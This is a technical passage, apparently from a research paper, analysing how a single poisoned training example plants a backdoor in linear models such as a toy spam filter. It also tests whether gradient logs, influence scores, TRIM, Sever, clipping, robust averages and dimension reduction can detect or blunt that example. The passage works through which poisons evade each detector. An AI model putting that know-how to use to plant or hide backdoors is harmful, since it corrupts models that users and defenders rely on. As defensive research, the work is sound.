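With the squared loss, the per-example gradient is C·(y − w·x)·x, the residual times the input. For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, it is C·(y − σ(w·x))·x, where σ(w·x) is the model's predicted probability of a 1. In both cases, only the number in front of x changes during training, so a log of per-example gradients contains every training example, including the poison, up to a scale factor.

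The first step usually reveals the scale too. If the weights start at zero, C = 1 and the labels are +1 and −1, each squared-loss gradient is plus or minus the example itself. In logistic regression, every predicted probability starts at ½, so each gradient is plus or minus half the example. At later steps, if the model has an intercept, dividing a gradient by its intercept entry recovers the features, including their scale.

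An auditor with such a log can calculate leverage and whitened distance without receiving the data. But the log is as sensitive as the data, so a company that shares it is in effect sharing the word counts of its users' emails.

Some detectors use the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input, rather than the training gradient. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) uses it to find suspicious words in text given to a trained language model. In a linear model, this gradient is the weight vector w for every input, so it gives no information beyond the weights.

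### One poison from the first step to the last

Suppose the toy spam filter counts repeated words. An attacker wants it to block legitimate mail that mentions "florbit", and submits an email that contains only that word, ten times, labelled as spam. This poison has length 10 and label 1 and lies in an unused direction. With the squared loss, C = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, training goes like this:

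| Step | Poison's residual | Length of the poison's gradient | Lengths of the three honest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 10 | 1.00 to 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.98 to 1.40 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 0.96 to 1.39 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.91 to 1.35 |
| End of training | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.31 to 0.65 |

The poisoned example's gradient starts out seven times as long as any clean email's. After about 23 steps, it is the shortest of the four and stays that way, because the model quickly fits an example with a long feature vector.

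At the end of training, the poisoned point's gradient exactly balances the regularisation of its imprint on the weights. Its last logged gradient therefore equals that imprint, 0.099, which an inspector could have read from the final weights.

The short counterpart of this poison, with length 0.1, has the same effect on the model. Its gradient has length 0.1 at the start of training and 0.099 at the end, and is always well below the length of every honest gradient. A filter for long gradients will therefore miss it at any point in training. The gradient's direction still reveals the poison, because no honest gradient has a component along "florbit".

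A long poison can also disrupt training. At the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier for the toy filter, the weight for "florbit" would overshoot and its error would grow about ninefold at each step. The error would grow at any rate above about 0.02. The team would notice that training had failed, but might lower the rate without looking for the example responsible.

Under the hinge loss, the poison contributes a gradient of length 10 at each step until its output reaches 1. After that, it contributes only when regularisation has shrunk the output below 1, which with a small learning rate eventually happens at about one step in 100. The weights are a weighted sum of the training examples, and the poison's final coefficient in that sum is 1/r² = 0.01, where r = 10 is the poison's length. The largest possible coefficient is C = 1. Programs that solve the dual problem report these coefficients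 directly, and a defender who sorts by them would rank the poison among the least important examples with nonzero coefficients.

The change is less extreme in logistic regression. The same poison's gradient starts at 5 and ends at 0.34. It stays above zero because the logistic loss keeps falling as the prediction becomes more confident.

### When the log contains only sums

Many training programs keep only the sum of the gradients at each step. For a linear model, a record of these sums is equivalent to a record of the weights, because anyone who knows the learning rate can calculate one from the other. When training has converged, the sum equals the weights, so the last entry adds no information.

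The early entries can still reveal the poison's gradient. Clean examples contribute nothing along a direction they don't use, so the summed gradient's component in that direction comes from the poison alone. An inspector with a clean reference set can isolate that component in the same way as an imprint in the weights. The first entry then distinguishes a poison of length 10 from its counterpart of length 0.1, which the final weights can't do.

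Early sums are even more useful when honest data vary little along the poison's direction. Along the direction of least variance in Spambase, the squared honest values add up to about 0.92. If the honest labels are unrelated to those values, the honest emails' contribution to the first sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.96. The poison of length 10 contributes 10, or about ten standard deviations. In a ridge model, the same poison contributes only 0.098 to the final weight along this direction, where clean weights vary by 0.35. But the poison's short counterpart, with length 0.19, contributes only 0.19 to the first sum, which is too small to distinguish from the honest contributions.

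If the team trains in batches and logs one gradient sum per batch, the poison affects only one batch in each pass through the data. Suppose 2,300 emails are shuffled into 23 batches of 100 before each pass, and the log lists the emails in each batch. The batch with the unusual sum in the first pass narrows the search to 100 emails. About five of those, including the poison, will be in the unusual batch again in the second pass, and after the third usually only the poison is left. The inspector can then identify it without reading any of the emails.

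An attacker who knows all the honest data could try to disguise the summed gradient. Using Hoang's gradient inversion, the attacker can craft one example that gives this sum any value at one chosen set of weights. But the weights change at every step, so a disguise designed for one step generally won't work at the next.

### Filters that compare gradients

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, looked for signs of poisoning that different attacks share. They trained models on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and compared the average gradients of the poisoned and clean pictures in each epoch (one pass through the data).

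In the first experiment, a linear model learned to tell dresses from coats using 10,800 clean pictures and 100 poisoned ones. Each poisoned picture was labelled as a dress and showed a dress with a coat faintly or strongly overlaid. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones and tended to point the opposite way. The difference in length was greater when the researchers added the same poisoned pictures while retraining a neural network that had already learned the clean data, because the clean gradients had shrunk by then.

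Hong and colleagues then tested a backdoor by putting a white square in the corner of 1% of the pictures, labelling them all as coats, and retraining the network with them. In the early epochs the poisoned gradients were again much larger than the clean ones, but by the end of training the difference had faded and the two no longer pointed in conflicting directions. The researchers explain that the network had learned the square as a new feature, which conflicted little with what it had already learned.

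In the toy filter, no honest example contradicts a poison in an unused direction, so the model fits it and its gradient shrinks. A targeted poison placed among honest examples with the opposite label keeps a large residual, because the model can't fit both. In one such case, Hong and colleagues retrained a model on 10,000 shopping records plus a single poison. Over 50 epochs, the poison's gradient averaged 7.5 times the length of the clean records' gradients.

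These ratios compare averages, and the researchers knew which examples were poisoned. A defender would also need to know how many honest examples have gradients as long as those of poisoned examples, which an average doesn't show. Looking for unusual directions isn't enough in high dimensions either. Hoang points out that honest gradients in random high-dimensional data are nearly at right angles to one another, so a poisoned gradient at right angles to all of them looks normal.

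Hong and colleagues proposed limiting every gradient during training rather than using gradients to identify poisoned data. Two years later, Yang and colleagues tested this approach against 500 poisoned images. It cut the attack's success rate from 25% to 2%, but also cut accuracy from 92% to 70%.

Yang and colleagues' own filter does try to remove the poison. After a warm-up period, it repeats these steps every few epochs:

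1. Within each class, it picks a set of representative examples whose gradients are as close as possible to those of the rest.
2. It assigns every example to its nearest representative.
3. It drops any representative to which no other example belongs.

When whole networks were trained for 200 epochs, this defense cut the success rate of the gradient-imitating attack from 45% to 1%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. It cut the success rate of a backdoor attack called Sleeper Agent from 79% to 12%, while accuracy fell from 94% to 88%. The researchers also found that only about 8% of the 500 poisoned images were responsible for the gradient-imitating attack's success, and these were the ones whose gradients became isolated.

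They suggest that an attacker could respond by making poisoned examples whose gradients stay close together. They argue that this would take a lot of computation and might weaken the attack, but they did not test it. An attacker with only one poisoned point has no others to cluster it with, which should make the point easier to filter out.

For a linear model, however, the warm-up makes the poison harder to detect. At the first step of the toy filter, the poison's gradient is at least 10 away from every honest one. By the end of training, it is 0.32 away from email 2's, closer than any two honest gradients are to each other. Under the hinge loss, a fitted poison usually has a gradient of exactly zero, just like every honest example outside the margin. The filter would have to run at the first step, but at that point the gradients are just the examples themselves, so comparing them within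 a class is the same as comparing the training data.

Yang and colleagues also save time by using only the gradient at the network's last layer. In a linear model with one output, this shortcut keeps the residual but discards the part that would expose the poison, the direction of x.

### Influence on clean predictions

Influence scores measure what would change if a training example were removed. The choice among the several kinds of score matters a great deal for detecting a backdoor.

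Validation influence is how much removing a training example changes the loss on held-out clean data. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) credits Koh and Liang (2017) with using an approximate formula to estimate this without retraining the model for each example. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly defines a training point's influence as the first-order change in a test loss when the point gets slightly more weight.

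Suppose the defender of the toy filter has one held-out email, a legitimate one containing "prize" and "meeting". Retraining without each training email in turn gives these results:

| Email removed | Squared loss on the held-out email | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | |
| Email 1 (honest) | 0.16 | −0.43 |
| Email 2 (honest) | 1.00 | +0.41 |
| Email 3 (honest) | 0.69 | +0.10 |
| Poison | 0.59 | 0 |

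A defender who removes the example scored as most harmful would throw out email 1, a clean, correctly labelled spam email, and keep the poison. More held-out emails wouldn't help, because removing a poison in an unused direction changes no predictions on clean inputs, so its validation influence is exactly zero. The approximate formula also gives zero, because the poison moves the weights only along its own direction and the loss on clean data doesn't depend on the weight in that direction.

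Rejection on negative impact is an older defence built on the same idea. Barreno, Nelson and their colleagues developed it for spam filters. The defender trains with and without a candidate example and rejects the candidate if it makes the filter less accurate. Hong and colleagues note that this relies on poison always damaging accuracy. A later version checks the effect on the attacker's target instead, but the defender has to know the target, which for a backdoor means knowing the patch.

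Data valuation assigns each example a share of the credit for the model's performance. *Delta-Influence* (2024) lists estimators based on the Shapley value, from game theory, among the main ways to do this. An example's Shapley value is the average change in performance on clean data when that example is added, taken over every possible order of adding the training examples one at a time. A poison in an unused direction doesn't change that performance, whichever honest examples came before it, so its value is also exactly zero. Honest examples can have negative values, so the poison may look more valuable than some of them.

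If honest data use the poison's direction, the poison's measured effect on clean performance is not exactly zero, but it may still be too small to notice. Peinemann and colleagues saw no loss of performance on clean data in their later experiments, which placed the poison in random directions, so a defender using rejection on negative impact would probably have kept the poison.

### Influence on the example's own prediction

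Self-influence is how much removing an example changes the prediction for that same example. For the poison of length 10, retraining without it lowers the output from 0.990 to zero, so its self-influence is 0.990. But the first-order formula that Koh and Liang popularised gives only 0.0098.

To see why, let the poison count k times in the loss, so that k = 1 is the poisoned model and k = 0 is the clean one. Let p be the clean model's prediction for the poison and s the quantity from the leverage formula, x_pᵀA⁻¹x_p. Repeating the earlier calculation with k in front of the poison's pull gives the prediction

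(p + k·s·y_p) / (1 + k·s)

The exact self-influence is the difference between its values at k = 1 and k = 0:

s·(y_p − p) / (1 + s) = h·(y_p − p)

where h = s/(1 + s) is the leverage. The first-order formula doesn't calculate this difference. It takes the slope of the prediction at k = 1 and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way down to k = 0. The slope is

s·(y_p − p) / (1 + s)² = h·(1 − h)·(y_p − p)

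so the first-order estimate is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − h). For this poison, s = 100 and the factor is 101. The prediction is 0.990 at k = 1, still 0.98 at k = 0.5 and 0.91 at k = 0.1. Nearly all of the fall happens close to k = 0, and the slope at k = 1 gives no hint of it.

For the toy filter, the missing factor reverses the ranking:

| Example | Leverage | Self-influence, first-order estimate | Self-influence, exact |
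|---|---|---|---|
| Email 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Email 2 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Email 3 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Poison | 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.99 |

The first-order estimate ranks the poison last by a wide margin, while exact deletion ranks it first. The honest emails also score highly because there are only three of them. In a data set the size of Spambase, a typical honest email would have an exact self-influence of about 0.025.

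*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes multiplying the usual estimate for each example by 1/(1 − h). For ridge regression this gives the exact answer, and Cook's 1977 deletion formula already included the same correction. The paper notes that Pregibon had found by 1981 that a similar correction works very well for deleting single examples in logistic regression. Its new step is to add up the corrected estimates to predict the effect of removing a group of examples. For the poison of length 10 in logistic regression, the first-order formula estimates that deletion would lower the output by 0.79, while the rescaled formula gives the correct value of 3.36.

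In comparisons with actual retraining on pictures, emails and sound recordings, the usual formula typically underestimated the effect of removing examples, and the rescaled one was much closer. The two formulas agreed when examples far outnumbered features or regularisation was strong. But a poison in an otherwise unused direction can have a leverage near 1 even in a very large data set, so a defender still needs the rescaled formula there.

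Neither formula applies directly to the hinge loss, because it has a kink at the margin. For an example in an unused direction, we can instead multiply its final coefficient by its squared length. For the poison this gives 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is exactly how much the model's output on it would fall if it were removed from training.

Even exact self-influence misses a short poison. The counterpart of length 0.1 has a leverage of 0.0099, so removing it changes its own prediction by only 0.0099, less than for a typical honest email in Spambase. The first-order formula gives the two poisons the same score, 0.0098, because h·(1 − h) stays the same when h is replaced by 1 − h. To expose the short poison, the defender has to measure its effect on a longer input in the same direction, such as a patched email.

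### Tracing a bad prediction back to its cause

Once a defender has found a suspicious prediction, influence scores can show which training examples caused it. Suppose the attacker adds "florbit" ten times to a legitimate email that otherwise contains only "meeting". The output rises from −0.69 to 0.30, and the filter blocks the email. Retraining without the poison lowers the output by 0.99, while removing any one honest email changes it by 0.19 at most, so the poison is clearly the cause.

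The first-order formula would get this wrong as well, giving the poison a score of 0.0098 and email 2 a score of 0.12, so the defender would blame a clean email. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) calls this kind of error a low-loss penalty, because standard scores shrink for examples that the model has already fitted. The paper reports that correcting for it often improves influence estimates tenfold or more. In a linear model, a defender can remove the penalty by dividing each gradient by its length, but this leaves only the direction of x, so a long poison can no longer be distinguished from a short one with the same direction.

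*Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* (2025) applies influence scores to models that guess which website someone is visiting on an anonymous network. The trainer starts with a few test examples that received abnormal labels and finds the training examples that most influenced them. The trainer then alters the test examples slightly and recalculates the scores. A backdoor's patch doesn't adapt to the alteration, so the scores of poisoned training examples change much more than those of clean ones.

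The same check would work on a word-based filter. If the defender changes "florbit" to "flarbit" in the blocked email, the patch disappears and the poison's influence on the output drops to zero. Das and colleagues similarly change one or two characters in each suspicious word of a language model's input to neutralize it.

Rubinstein and Hopkins ran the closest test to a one-point attack. They trained a logistic regression to tell cars from trucks, using 2,048 features from a frozen network and 9,600 pictures. They then added one test picture with the wrong label to the training set and estimated how much removing it would change the model's output for that picture. They repeated this with different pictures, and the rescaled influence formula was much closer to the true change than the usual one.

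This shows that the correction matters for a single poison, but the researchers already knew which picture they had added. They didn't report how highly it would have ranked among the 9,600 honest ones, or how many honest pictures a defender would have had to discard along with it. The added picture was also a targeted poison rather than a backdoor. Rubinstein and Hopkins say they don't expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

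### When a gradient log is worth keeping

A team that keeps its data, starting weights and batch order can recalculate every gradient, so logging them adds no information. A full log for 2,300 emails with 57 features takes about 131,000 numbers per pass. If the team keeps the data, it can log just the 2,300 residuals and calculate the gradients from those.

A log of training gradients is useful if someone tampers with the data after training. If the spammer gets the poison email deleted from the company's archive, the archive looks clean, but the log still contains the email's first gradient. An auditor could find the missing email by comparing the log with the archive.

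Gradients might make a poison easier to find in practice, even if they add no information in principle. To test this, researchers could train many linear models, half of them with one poison point, and give each defender a different record of the same runs. One would get the training data, another the per-example gradients, a third the summed gradient for each batch, and a fourth only the final weights. All would have the same clean reference set and permitted false-alarm rate. The poison points would include long ones and their short counterparts, both in directions that the clean data does not use and in directions that it uses slightly. Each would have to reach a set success rate with a patch of limited length.

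The arithmetic above suggests that a defender with per-example gradients would do no better than one with the data. A defender with batch sums should find most long poison points but miss short ones wherever honest data also have components in the poison's direction. If per-example gradients did work better than the data, the speed at which a model fits each example would be a useful warning sign that data filters overlook. Otherwise, teams training linear models would do better to keep a tamper-proof copy of their training data than a log of the gradients.

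## Whether robust losses, robust averages and fewer dimensions remove the imprint

A defender who can't find the poison may still be able to train a model that is less sensitive to it. Statisticians developed methods for this long before data poisoning was a concern. Published tests of these methods mostly use many poison points and measure the error on clean data, so they don't show what happens to a backdoor from a single point. For a linear model, we can calculate this.

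The table below shows the effect of the poison of length 10 with a label of 1 on a ridge model with C = 1, when the poison lies in an unused direction or in the directions of least variance in Spambase and Phishing. We assume that the clean model outputs zero for the poison.

| | Unused direction | Spambase | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared honest values along the direction | 0 | 0.92 | 150 |
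| Poison's residual after training | 0.0099 | 0.019 | 0.60 |
| Length of the poison's gradient after training | 0.099 | 0.19 | 6.0 |
| Weight that the poison adds along the direction | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.040 |

Only in Phishing do the honest data resist the poison enough to leave it with a large residual.

### The Huber loss

The Huber loss equals the squared loss when the residual is below a threshold. Above the threshold it grows linearly, so an example's pull on the weights stops growing with its residual.

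With a threshold of 1, the Huber loss doesn't reduce the poison's influence in any of the three columns, because the poison's residual is always below 1. In an unused direction, the threshold would have to be below 0.0099 to make a difference, and nearly all clean examples would then have residuals above it too.

The Huber loss protects against extreme labels. A poison of length 1 with a label of 100 leaves an imprint of 50 in an unused direction under ridge regression, but only 1 under the Huber loss. The Huber loss doesn't protect against extreme inputs, because an example's gradient is its residual times its features, and the threshold caps only the residual. A long poison also needs only a very small residual to maintain its imprint.

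### Trimmed regression and where it starts

In the 1980s, Peter Rousseeuw proposed fitting a regression only to the examples with the smallest squared residuals and ignoring the rest. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) adapts this idea to poisoning in a method called TRIM. The defender estimates how many examples are poisoned, then:

1. fits a model to a random subset that leaves out that many examples;
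2. calculates the residual of every training example under this model;
3. fits a new model to the examples with the smallest residuals, leaving out the same number as before;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

Suppose the defender of the toy spam filter knows that one email is poisoned. The training set contains the three honest emails and the poison, which repeats "florbit" ten times and is labeled "spam". TRIM first fits the model to three of these four emails. If those three include the poison, its residual is only 0.0099, by far the smallest, so TRIM keeps it and discards an honest email. TRIM discards the poison only if the first subset leaves it out, which is true of one of the four possible subsets.

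With 2,300 honest emails, TRIM has a 1 in 2,301 chance of starting without the poison. A model trained without the poison has a residual of 1 on that point and above 1 on every email it misclassifies. On data like Spambase, classifiers get about 17% of test emails wrong, so even if TRIM started without the poison, it would probably discard a misclassified email and let the poison back in.

Trying many starting subsets doesn't help if the defender keeps the result with the lowest loss:

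| Email left out of the toy training set | Ridge objective for the other three |
|---|---|
| Email 1 (the only genuine spam) | 0.31 |
| Email 3 | 0.42 |
| Email 2 | 0.50 |
| Poison | 0.58 |

The lowest loss comes from discarding the only genuine spam email and keeping the poison.

An older method called RANSAC fits a model to a small random sample and treats examples with large errors as outliers. A sample of 100 from 2,301 emails has only a 4% chance of including the poison. A model fitted without the poison would have a residual of 1 on it, so RANSAC would treat it as an outlier if the threshold is below 1. In regression, the attacker can get around this by choosing a label of 0.1 and using a patch ten times as long.

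*Manipulating Machine Learning* tested TRIM on datasets of medicine doses, loans and house prices, at poisoning rates of 4% to 20%. In most experiments, TRIM's error was less than 1% above that of a model trained on clean data. RANSAC and the Huber loss sometimes did worse than no defence. These attacks aimed to raise the overall error, so the poisoned points had to depart from the pattern in the clean data, which tends to give them large residuals.

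TRIM also has a guarantee, but only for the best possible subset, which the algorithm may not find. With one poison and n honest examples, the model's average squared error on at least n − 1 of the honest examples is at most n/(n − 1) times the clean model's loss. For 2,300 emails, that factor is 1.0004. But an undefended model with a poison in an unused direction also meets this guarantee, because it gives the same outputs as the clean model on honest examples.

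TRIM also depends on the defender's estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) ran TRIM with estimates from 0% to 10%. Estimates that were too low left some poison in, and estimates that were too high removed useful clean data. A higher estimate wouldn't help against a long poison that the first model has already fitted, because TRIM removes examples with large residuals first.

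The short counterpart of this poison, with length 0.1, ends with a residual of 0.99. TRIM could remove it from data that the model otherwise fits well, but probably not from data like Spambase.

### Looking for a shared direction in the gradients

*Sever* (2018) assumes that harmful examples have large gradients that point in a common direction. After training a model, the method subtracts the average gradient from each example's gradient and finds the direction in which these centered gradients vary most. It scores each example by the squared component of its centered gradient along that direction, removes some of the highest-scoring examples, and retrains.

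In the toy filter, email 1 scores 0.34, email 3 scores 0.21 and email 2 scores 0.015. The poison scores less than 0.0001, so Sever would remove the genuine spam email first.

More honest data would not make the poison easier to find. In an unused direction, the poison's final gradient equals its imprint, which can't exceed 0.5 when C = 1 and the label is 1. The poison therefore adds at most 0.25 to the sum of squared gradients along any direction, while thousands of honest examples can add far more.

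Sever has a better chance of detecting the poison in a direction where honest examples have large components. In the Phishing column, the poison's final gradient has length 6.0, or 36 when squared. If honest residuals are typically about 0.5, the squared honest gradients along the same direction add up to roughly 38. But Sever scores examples only along the direction where gradients vary most, which may not be the data's direction of least variance.

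### Which weights poisoning can produce

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) asked in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* how much poison an attacker needs to make training end at a chosen set of weights. Their attacker can give the poison any features. With the squared loss and unrestricted labels, any share of poison above zero is enough to reach any target. With the logistic and hinge losses, the share must exceed a threshold for some targets.

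The reason is that each example can do only so much to hold the weights in place. When training ends, the pulls of all the examples add up to w. Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives |w|² on one side and a contribution from each example on the other. With C = 1, the largest contribution a poison can make is:

- unlimited with the squared loss, because the attacker can choose an enormous label;
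- 1 with the hinge loss;
- about 0.28 with the logistic loss.

Under the squared loss, one poison point was enough to give the toy filter the reversed weights of −1 for "prize", 1 for "meeting" and 0 for "invoice", for which |w|² is 2. With the hinge loss, each honest email contributes −1, so the poison points must contribute 5 in total, which takes five of them. With the logistic loss, each honest email contributes −0.73, so the poison points must contribute 4.19, which takes 16 of them.

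This contradicts part of Hoang's claim that one point can give an undefended linear or logistic regression any weights. Hoang's proof holds for linear regression. For logistic regression, the example Hoang constructs doesn't generally have the gradient the proof needs. For targets such as the reversed filter, no single example has that gradient.

The threshold doesn't prevent a backdoor in an unused direction. At the clean weights, the honest examples already balance the regularisation, and adding a weight *a* along the unused direction doesn't change their pulls. The poison therefore has to contribute only *a*², which a single point can do if *a* is small enough.

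### Clipping gradients

Instead of changing the loss, the defender can change how training combines the gradients. A clipped mean shortens every gradient longer than a set limit before averaging. (Private training also does this, but then adds noise.)

Suppose the defender of the toy filter clips gradients to a maximum length of 1. The poisoned point's first gradient has length 10, so clipping cuts it to a tenth. But at the ridge solution, the poisoned point's gradient has a length of only 0.099, and the honest points' gradients have lengths from 0.31 to 0.65. All of these are below 1, so clipping doesn't change the balance of gradients at that solution.

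Clipping delays the imprint but does not prevent it. For a linear model, clipping amounts to giving each example a Huber loss with its own threshold, so the objective still has a single minimum and training still reaches it. With a learning rate of 0.001, the poison's residual falls to 0.1 after 95 steps with clipping and after 23 without it.

If C = 1 and the poison's label is between −1 and 1, no limit above 0.5 can reduce an imprint in an unused direction. A limit of 0.01 would cap the imprint at 0.01, but it would also clip every honest gradient in the toy filter.

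Clipping works better when the honest data also have a component along the poison's direction. In the Phishing column, a clipping limit of 1 would cut the poison's final pull from 6.0 to 1 and its effect on the weight from 0.040 to 0.007, provided the honest gradients were short enough not to be clipped.

### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the gradients separately for each feature. Only the poisoned point has a nonzero gradient for "florbit", so the median for that feature is zero and its weight never changes.

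The same happens to any word that appears in fewer than half of the emails. In the toy filter, "prize" appears in one honest email of three, so its weight stays at zero. Nearly all words in real email are this rare, so a word-based filter trained this way would learn almost nothing.

A trimmed mean is less drastic. If it drops the highest and lowest value for each feature and averages the rest, it blocks "florbit" and any other word that appears in only one email, but the model can still learn from words that appear in several.

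The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Each gradient pulls on it with the same force regardless of its length, which limits the effect of a very long gradient but gives a very short one as much influence as any other.

The table compares these methods for a poison in one unused feature. It assumes 2,300 honest emails, each with a gradient of length 0.5 at the end of training, and a defender who multiplies each average by the number of examples so that the result replaces the usual sum.

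| How training combines gradients | Imprint of a poison of length 10 | Imprint of a poison of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Clipped at 1 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Geometric median | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0 | 0 |

The geometric median barely changes the long poison's imprint and makes the short poison's imprint five times as large. Regularisation stops the weight at 0.5, the length of the honest gradients, unless the model fits the poison before the weight reaches that value.

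The two coordinate-wise methods work here because the poison uses a feature that no honest email has. They are less reliable when the unused direction is a combination of features. A poison of length 10 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image has an initial gradient of only 0.18 per number. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, many honest images have larger gradients, so a trimmed mean would usually keep the poison's gradient.

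The coordinate-wise median can even create a weight in an unused direction without any poison. For example, in the honest gradients (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), the third number is always the sum of the first two. This isn't true of their coordinate-wise median, (0, 0, 1).

Robust averages make it harder to replace the whole model. For the geometric median without regularisation, Hoang shows that P poison points can hold a linear regression at a target if and only if the honest gradients there, each rescaled to length 1, sum to a vector no longer than P. For the reversed toy filter, the sum has length 1.85, so the attacker needs two poison points instead of one. For 2,300 honest gradients in unrelated directions, the sum is typically about 48 long, so one poison point would fall far short. In an unused direction, one is enough because the honest gradients already cancel out at the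 clean weights.

### A theorem about robust averages in many dimensions

Hoang's main theorem shows that an attacker can overcome the clipped mean and the geometric median when the model has enough parameters. Let D be the number of parameters, H the number of honest examples and P the number of poison points. If

D ≥ 169·H²/P²

and some other conditions hold, then for any target weights the attacker can almost certainly choose poison that makes them a stationary point, meaning a point where the combined gradient is zero. Against the clipped mean, the attacker calculates the poison from the honest gradients. Against the geometric median, an attacker of a linear regression doesn't need to know the honest data and can simply draw random inputs and label each one with the target model's output. The theorem shows that training would stay at the target once it arrived, but not that it would necessarily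 arrive.

Intuitively, an honest gradient that points in a random direction has only about 1/√D of its length pointing the right way, while an attacker can point every poison gradient exactly the wrong way. The combined strength of H honest gradients is therefore roughly H/√D, compared with P for P poison gradients. The proof shows that the honest gradients, after clipping or rescaling, have a combined strength of at most 13·H/√D, and squaring 13 gives the 169 in the theorem.

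With 100 honest examples for each poison point, D must be at least 169 × 100², or about 1.7 million. Hoang concludes that linear models with more than a few million parameters are highly insecure when trained on web data.

However, the theorem also requires at least 1,024 parameters, honest inputs spread evenly over all directions, and

H ≥ 6,272·D·ln D

For 1.7 million parameters, this means about 150 billion honest examples and therefore about 1.5 billion poison points.

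With a single poison point, the two conditions contradict each other. The first becomes D ≥ 169·H². Putting this into the second gives

H ≥ 6,272 × 169 × H²·ln D

which would require 1 ≥ 1,059,968·H·ln D. That is impossible with even one honest example. The smallest case that the theorem covers has 1,024 parameters, about 45 million honest examples and about 18 million poison points. Hoang also gives a version for smaller data sets, but it needs at least 728·√(H·ln D) poison points, which is far more than one.

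The theorem therefore doesn't prove that one point can defeat robust averaging. The imprints in the table above are evidence of a more limited weakness, since the poison there adds a backdoor but leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

### Using fewer dimensions

A poison can't leave an imprint in a direction the model can't use. The simplest way to remove such directions from a spam filter is to ignore every word that appears in only one training email. A single poison email can't make a made-up word appear in a second email, so this rule removes "florbit" with almost no downside. But if "Hong" and "Kong" always appear together in honest email, the difference between their counts is an unused direction made of two common words. The rule wouldn't block a poison email that contains "Hong" without "Kong".

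Principal component analysis can find such combinations. According to Peinemann and colleagues, earlier theoretical work found that the directions with the least variance are the best ones for a backdoor when the honest data follow a bell curve, which supports dropping those directions.

Suppose a defender with 2,300 emails rescales each feature to a standard deviation of 1. The squared honest values along a direction then add up to 2,300 on average. The defender drops every direction in which they add up to less than 230. For C = 1 and a label of 1, the largest change that one poison can make to the weight along a direction is

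1 / (2·√(1 + S))

where S is the sum of squared honest values and the clean model's output for the poison is zero. In the remaining directions this is at most 0.033, compared with 0.5 in an unused direction, so the attacker would need a patch at least 30 long to add 1 to an output.

The poison can distort the choice of directions if the defender runs the analysis on the poisoned data. A poison of length 10 adds only 100 to the sum of squares along its direction, so the defender drops that direction anyway. A poison longer than about 15 would keep its direction in the model and leave an imprint of up to 0.066, but a point that long in an otherwise unused direction would be easy to find by its whitened distance. The defender can avoid the distortion by choosing the directions from a clean reference set.

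A related method by Liu and colleagues (2017) assumes that honest features lie in a lower-dimensional space and fits the regression there. If the method recovers that space correctly, it removes any poison at right angles to it. *Manipulating Machine Learning* objects that real data rarely satisfy the assumptions behind the guarantees for this and similar methods.

Dropping directions reduces accuracy when they help to predict the label. Hoang measured this trade-off with 5,000 artificial examples in which each feature mattered less than the one before. As the number of features in the model grew, the error first fell, because the model had more information, and then rose, because the attacker had more dimensions to exploit. The best number of features was smaller when there was more poison. In a regression trained with a trimmed mean, two poisoned gradients among 5,002 did serious damage.

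In that experiment, keeping 500 of the 5,000 features loses about a quarter of the information, measured by squared weights. A real defender using principal component analysis could lose more, because that method orders directions by variance, while Hoang ordered the features by importance. For example, a rare word can be an excellent sign of spam but have very little variance.

Hoang found the same pattern on MNIST and FashionMNIST with linear classifiers on varying numbers of random features, trained with a trimmed mean in batches of 1,000 images. The largest models did very badly even when at most 1% of the data were poisoned.

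The attacks in these experiments were stronger than one training point could be. The attacker supplied poisoned gradients directly and could change them at every step, whereas a fixed example can move a linear model's weights only along the line of its own feature vector. The smallest attack that Hoang describes for the image data had one poisoned gradient in every batch, or 60 in each pass through the data. The experiments measured the error on clean data and didn't test a backdoor.

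### Limiting the length of inputs

The attacker also needs the model to accept a patched input. In an unused direction, the ridge imprint of a poison with label 1 is largest at r = 1/√C, where it equals √C/2. A patch of length L along that direction can therefore change the output by no more than

L·√C / 2

With C = 1, the patch must have a length of at least 2 to add 1 to the output, whatever poison the attacker used. Lowering C to 0.01 raises this minimum to 20. The corresponding limit is L·√C for the hinge loss and about 0.53·L·√C for the logistic loss.

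A defender can limit the patch's length, L, by rejecting long inputs. If an email has length 1 and the patch is at right angles to it, the patched email has length √(1 + L²), so rejecting everything longer than 2 limits L to about 1.73.

The next table applies this limit to the idealised spam filter from the earlier privacy calculation, with one unused direction added. That filter has 2,300 training emails of length 1, 57 features, and labels of 0.5 and −0.5. The smaller labels halve the largest possible imprint.

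| C | Typical size of a clean output | Largest change from the patch | Largest change if the poison is also no longer than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

The patch can almost cancel a typical output at C = 1, but at C = 0.01 it can change the output by less than a third of its typical size, or by about an eighth if the defender applies the same length limit to training emails. Stronger regularisation also makes the model fit the honest data less closely, so the defender has to check how much accuracy the model loses.

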